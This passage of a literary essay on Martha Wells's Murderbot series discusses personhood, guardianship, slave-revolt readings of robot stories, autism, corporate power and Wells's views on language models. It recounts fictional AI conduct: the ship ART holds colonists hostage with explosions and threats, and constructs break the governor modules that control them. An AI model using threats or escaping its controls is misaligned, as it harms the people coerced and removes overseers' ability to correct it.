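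ART goes further when colonists on a nearby planet, infected by the alien technology, capture Murderbot. It proposes to hold the whole colony hostage. The humans object, and after a heated argument ART accepts a stealth rescue led by Three. According to SuperSummary, it still gets the colonists to negotiate by setting off huge explosions in the colony and threatening more. ART had restrained itself on the voyage to RaviHyral, when nobody aboard could overrule it, so its restraint seems to be weakest when someone it loves is in danger.

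Murderbot watches the recording of its own rescue and is stunned that so many people came for it. Later, while Murderbot is in isolation for decontamination, it and ART finish the serial *Timestream Defenders Orion*. ART invites Murderbot to join the next mission, and Murderbot admits that it might go.

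## Personhood, and what the book has to do with real AI

When ART asks Murderbot to join its next mission, it assumes Murderbot is free to refuse, though under Corporation Rim law Murderbot is property and has no say in where it goes. Its legal owner is Dr. Mensah, the friend who bought it to set it free.

### Person, human and citizen

Wells distinguishes between being a person, a human and a citizen, which robot stories often treat as the same thing. A person, roughly as she uses the word, has a mind and wishes of their own. A human is a member of a species, and a citizen is anyone who has that status under the law. Murderbot is a person throughout the series and never becomes human, and its legal status depends on which jurisdiction it is in.

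Murderbot doesn't long to be human, as Wells said in Breaking the Glass Slipper's *Five questions with Martha Wells* (2018), an interview published a month before *Artificial Condition*. Many other fictional machines do, and the android Data in *Star Trek* is probably the best known of them. Murderbot mostly wants people to leave it alone while it works out what it does want. The novella supports this, since Murderbot takes no pleasure in looking more human after its surgery.

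The same distinction appears in *Fugitive Telemetry*, a 2021 Murderbot novella, when Murderbot needs an ID that others on Preservation's station will see in the feed. Menendez (2022) goes through its options in *Rebel Cyborgs*, a talk recorded for a Fantastika Journal symposium. Rin, a human name it has used before, would let the humans forget what it is, and a bare string of numbers would make them think of a bot. Murderbot settles on "SecUnit," and Menendez takes this as a way of making people deal with it as the mixture it is.

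The law can also make the opposite mistake and treat something without a mind as a person. Wells told Scientific American that the Corporation Rim grew out of the idea of corporate personhood, which she thinks ends with a company counting as more of a person than an individual human. In the Rim, the company that built Murderbot can enforce contracts and own property, including Murderbot.

### Owners and guardians

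Because Murderbot is legally property in *Artificial Condition*, it cannot take a job under its own identity, and anyone who caught it would be recovering goods rather than kidnapping somebody. The law also sometimes classes constructs as deadly weapons, which makes some sense because a SecUnit has guns built into its arms. But since nobody can wrong a weapon, a court that starts from this classification can ask how dangerous Murderbot is and who is responsible for it, but not whether anyone has mistreated it.

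Preservation makes bots citizens and gives each one a human guardian. Murderbot uses this status as cover when it tells transports that it is a free bot on its way home to its guardian. Mensah does offer it that status at the end of *All Systems Red*, along with the chance to study anything it likes, but Murderbot decides that "guardian is a nicer word than owner" and leaves.

Murderbot objects to having a guardian, however kind, because someone else would still answer for it. It also expects that on Preservation it would have to change, and talk to humans as though it were one of them. Menendez concludes that to be a person there, Murderbot would have to behave as a human. That seems slightly unfair to Mensah, because no law obliges Murderbot to make conversation. Murderbot dreads social pressure, which full citizenship would not remove.

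There are better reasons for the arrangement than Murderbot admits. A SecUnit that has just left the Rim has no money or family and has never chosen where to live. It also carries weapons among people who did not agree to the risk. Somebody has to speak for it if its former owners come looking for it, and answer to the neighbours if it makes a terrible mistake. Wells's later account of Three, a freed SecUnit that acts on whatever idea comes into its head, could support the case for guardians. Mensah's legal hold on Murderbot also stops the company from taking it back.

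This makes a good case for helping a newcomer for a year or two, but a poor one for giving every bot a guardian because it is a bot. Because Preservation's rule depends on what someone is, it covers a bot that has managed its own affairs for decades as well as one that arrived last week, but not an incompetent adult human. Murderbot has kept itself and many humans alive through several plots against them, and it is hard to see which decisions it still needs supervision to make.

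The people of Preservation partly accept this. In *Exit Strategy*, the fourth book, Mensah's colleague Pin-Lee gives Murderbot false identity cards and money before it has agreed to come with them, so that it will know it is not "some kind of prisoner or pet." Mensah tells it about a small movement for the full citizenship of constructs and high-level bots, and suggests that it help by telling its story in a documentary. The cards probably do more for Murderbot's freedom than the guardianship, since they let it leave. Wells told Scientific American that people in Preservation still have prejudices, but "they are actually working on them."

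### The slave revolt as a monster story

Wells gave her fullest account of what the series is about in her 2024 Jack Williamson Lecture at Eastern New Mexico University. She said that many people had taken *All Systems Red* for a cute robot story, which puzzled her, because she thought she was writing about slavery, personhood and bodily autonomy. Grossberg (2025), in *Achieving personhood, escaping slavery and defending bodily autonomy*, quotes her best example of this misreading. In a major review of *Artificial Condition*, the reviewer had wondered why Murderbot was so wary of humans when they were all so nice to it. Wells pointed out that the book includes an enslaved ComfortUnit. Rami, Maro and Tapan, who are nice to Murderbot, also take it for an augmented human for most of the story.

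The lecture goes back to *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that brought the word "robot" into English. In the play, a corporation manufactures artificial workers, who revolt. In the passage Liptak reprints in *Machine revolt*, Wells says that Čapek was plainly against enslaving sentient beings, but that many of his successors were less clear. Their stories treat it as acceptable to create a mind solely to serve. When the machine objects, it goes on a rampage, and brave humans have to stop it.

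In an essay for the New Scientist Book Club, *Sci-fi author Martha Wells, author of the Murderbot series*, Wells writes that the humans of the Rim expect a rogue SecUnit to start killing because they half know what they have done to it, and know how they would feel in its place. Their fear comes largely from guilt, and they then use the imagined rampage as an excuse to keep constructs enslaved.

In *Artificial Condition*, ART asks why Murderbot dislikes serials with SecUnits in them. Murderbot answers that the SecUnits are always villains or villains' helpers, "heartless killing machines" that could turn on their clients at any moment. Murderbot has, in a sense, grown up on stories about what it is, and when it sets out for Ganaka Pit, it is afraid that they are true.

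Wells credits part of her argument to Ann Leckie, whose novel *Ancillary Justice* also has an enslaved artificial mind as narrator. Freethought Blogs' *You've all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* reproduces the lines Wells quoted. Leckie says that stories about AI taking over are essentially about slave revolts, with the slaves recast as immensely powerful villains, and that they teach audiences to see real oppressed people who want justice as a threat to everyone's existence.

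Put as a chain of premises, the argument that Wells and Leckie share looks like this:

1. Anyone who creates a thinking, feeling being only to serve them has made a slave.
2. A slave who fights for freedom has a just cause.
3. The usual robot uprising story makes the owners its heroes and the rebels its monsters.
4. Such a story therefore sides with slaveholders, and it strengthens the habit of seeing real oppressed people as monsters too.

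The first premise holds for Murderbot, who can suffer and never agreed to serve. The second needs a limit, since a just cause does not excuse every killing done for it. Murderbot applies that limit when it rejects the ComfortUnit's proposal to kill all the humans, and when it later frees the ComfortUnit with a warning. The fourth step's claim about real people is a claim about how stories affect audiences, which would need some evidence.

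Leckie's evidence is mostly personal. In a guest of honour speech, posted as *Vericon 2016 GoH Speech* (Leckie, 2017), she remembers being stranded at night with a flat tyre in a poor, mostly black neighbourhood. People offered to change the tyre and kept asking whether she was all right. The tow truck driver told her she was lucky nothing had happened. She had expected trouble too, and she blames a story she had absorbed without noticing, in which oppressed people will do to others what was done to them. She connects the same story to householders and police who shoot black people they mistake for a threat. Her explanation is plausible, but that fear is far older than robots, so films about killer machines could at most have added to it.

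A more serious objection is that a dangerous machine need not be oppressed. A reader posting as chrislawson under the Freethought Blogs article agrees that many uprising stories are thinly disguised slave revolts, but thinks a real disaster would more likely come from a machine that carried out a badly tested instruction too well, for example by turning a huge share of the world's resources into some stupid widget. Treating such a machine kindly would not help, because it would have no grievance.

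Leckie runs into this problem with one of her own examples. She makes fun of the fear, which she attributes to Elon Musk, that a superintelligent spam filter might kill all humans as the most efficient way to end spam. The story may be silly, but it isn't a slave revolt, because the filter isn't acting out of resentment. Wells supplies another counterexample at Ganaka Pit, where the cause was malware, not revenge. Leckie does say that the dangers of real AI deserve thought, and asks only that people separate them from what a familiar story has led them to assume. Read that way, her argument is sound. It gives people a reason to distrust their fear of a resentful machine, but it doesn't address the danger from an indifferent one.

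The same commenter asks why anyone would build a machine for a job and then make it able to resent the job. In the novella, the resentment is a side effect of the intelligence. Whether a real machine could have the intelligence without the resentment is a separate question.

### Masks and companies

Many autistic readers recognised themselves in Murderbot before Wells saw the resemblance. In *I Don't Want to Be Human*, Anderson (2024) examines their response and compares the governor module to masking, in which many autistic people hide their natural behaviour to pass as non-autistic. Much in the books supports this comparison. The module punishes sulking and disrespect, and even without it Murderbot finds ordinary conversation exhausting.

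Anderson's reading may fit the disguise in *Artificial Condition* even better than it fits the module. Murderbot does its most deliberate masking after it has disabled the module, when it imitates a human in crowds and has its body altered to improve the imitation. It does this because it knows what will happen if people notice what it is, not because a device forces it to. This is closer to how autistic people experience masking, since they have no single device to hack.

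Some autistic people object to any robot written with autistic traits. *Murderbot an Autistic Coded Robot Done Right* (2022), an essay on Tor.com, explains that such characters can reinforce the false belief that autistic people have no feelings, which has helped to excuse their abuse, but it defends Murderbot as an excellent exception. Murderbot clearly has feelings, and complains about them throughout its narration. According to Anderson, Wells at first resisted readers' diagnosis of the character as autistic. In 2025 she told Scientific American that she had thought she was describing how everyone's mind works, and had not known she was probably autistic until people asked how she portrayed neurodiversity so well.

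Menendez focuses more on who profits. She contrasts the series with technological posthumanism, the belief that intelligent machines will inherit progress from humanity, either by lifting people up or wiping them out. In Wells's future, machines do neither, and constructs remain equipment even though they are smarter than their owners in many ways, because a company earns more from a SecUnit than from a citizen. Menendez concludes that corporate capitalism can never produce people, because corporations will always redefine the word to keep control of what they make.

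Menendez draws her evidence from the whole series. SecUnits record their clients' conversations so that the company can sell the data, and constructs contain human tissue partly because it was cheap. She contrasts this with the help that constructs give each other. In *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot offers to free a CombatUnit, a construct built for war, that is trying to kill it, and finds it surprisingly hard to make a case for free will to someone who has never had any. In *Network Effect*, Murderbot sends Three the code to break its governor module before Three has agreed to do anything in return. Menendez is right to stress the order of events, because it shows that Murderbot hopes for help but doesn't make Three's freedom conditional on it.

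She overreaches when she says that SecUnits' murderous reputation made them a scapegoat for a company's sabotage at Ganaka Pit. The official register does not mention SecUnits at all, so the companies seem to have hidden the story instead of blaming them. Preservation is also a problem for her larger thesis. No corporation runs that society, yet its people still decided that a bot needs a guardian. Fear and habit can apparently keep someone from full citizenship even without a profit motive.

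Readers with quite different politics have also found support for their views in the series. Grossberg, who founded the Libertarian Futurist Society, praises it for defending self-ownership against companies that use force. He and Menendez could agree about almost everything that happens to Murderbot, but they would disagree about whether the Rim is capitalism or a betrayal of it. Wells doesn't need to settle that question for her plots to work.

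### What Wells says about language models

Wells does not think today's AI is like her characters. In 2025, Scientific American asked her whether ChatGPT and other large language models, programs that produce text using patterns learned from human writing, should count as people. She answered that Murderbot is a machine intelligence and ChatGPT is not. She considers "artificial intelligence" a marketing name for powerful algorithms with no sentient mind behind them, and thinks a real one is probably "years and years and years away." In her New Scientist essay, she rated the text bots as no more sentient than a coffee cup and much less useful.

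She also wondered in the interview whether affection for fictional machines had helped what she called the "scam" of AI to take hold. She suggested that decades of stories about likeable robots and talking ships have made people ready to believe that a product with the same label is the same kind of thing, and that companies take advantage of this. She offered this as a guess. If she is right, Murderbot and ART may have contributed to the problem. Stories may also have taught people to trust products that don't deserve it, in addition to making them fear machines that deserve sympathy, as she argued in the lecture.

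In 2026, Wells told Wendell that language models "mostly can't really do what they're purported to be doing." That is no longer a good description, since AI systems now prove new theorems and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

None of this establishes whether such a system feels anything. A proof shows that a system can do mathematics, but Wells's claim about sentience could be true even of a system that could do all of mathematics. Her books also treat capability and sentience as separate. The Rim's companies have never doubted that SecUnits are capable, which is why they rent them out, but that capability has not earned any SecUnit its freedom. ART's manner towards Murderbot changes because of a set of recordings of pain.

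Even so, Wells may be too confident in the coffee cup comparison. Scientists have no agreed test for sentience in a machine, and another science fiction writer, Slonczewski, has reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Biped Without Lanthanides*, a talk at the University of California, Davis, Slonczewski argues for granting AI systems presumptive personhood, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deny it. Slonczewski also points to American state legislators who are trying to ban AI from owning property or marrying a human. Lawmakers have begun to decide the status of these systems while the facts about their minds are still in dispute, much as happened in the Rim.

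The comparison with Wells's world partly holds. Companies build today's AI systems to do paid work, decide what they may do, and own them. Slonczewski remarks that their makers want an intelligence general enough to replace human workers, while selling it as a tool held in check by "guardrails." The designers of SecUnits wanted much the same combination.

Murderbot narrates its own fear and boredom, and readers can trust that it really feels them because Wells wrote the character that way. A language model can also write that it is frightened, but it has learned from human writing how frightened people sound, so the sentence is much weaker evidence of fear coming from a model than it is in the novel.

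Constructs like Murderbot also differ physically from language models. A construct has human neural tissue, and its governor module hurts it. Developers discourage a language model from giving certain answers by adjusting its parameters, and nobody has shown that this hurts the model. Readers who doubt that a machine could suffer can still believe that Murderbot does, because part of its brain is human tissue.

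ART is closer to real AI than Murderbot is, because it is wholly mechanical, was made by an institution to work with people, and is very good at talking. Wells also explains less about ART than about any other character. She gives it a childhood in a human family and many feelings, and asks the reader to accept that circuits alone can have feelings. Most readers happily accept this. Wells vividly imagines what such a mind might be like, but her story isn't evidence that anyone has built one or could.

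### The television series

Apple's ten-episode first season of *Murderbot* began on 16 May 2025. Wells told Wendell in 2026 that the second season will adapt *Artificial Condition*, *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy*, and that ART is a "big role" the producers had yet to cast. Apple announced 25 new cast members on 19 August 2026, but in *Apple's Sci-Fi Show About A Killer Robot Who Just Wants To Watch*, Parrish (2026) could only guess who would voice ART. The season had no firm release date.
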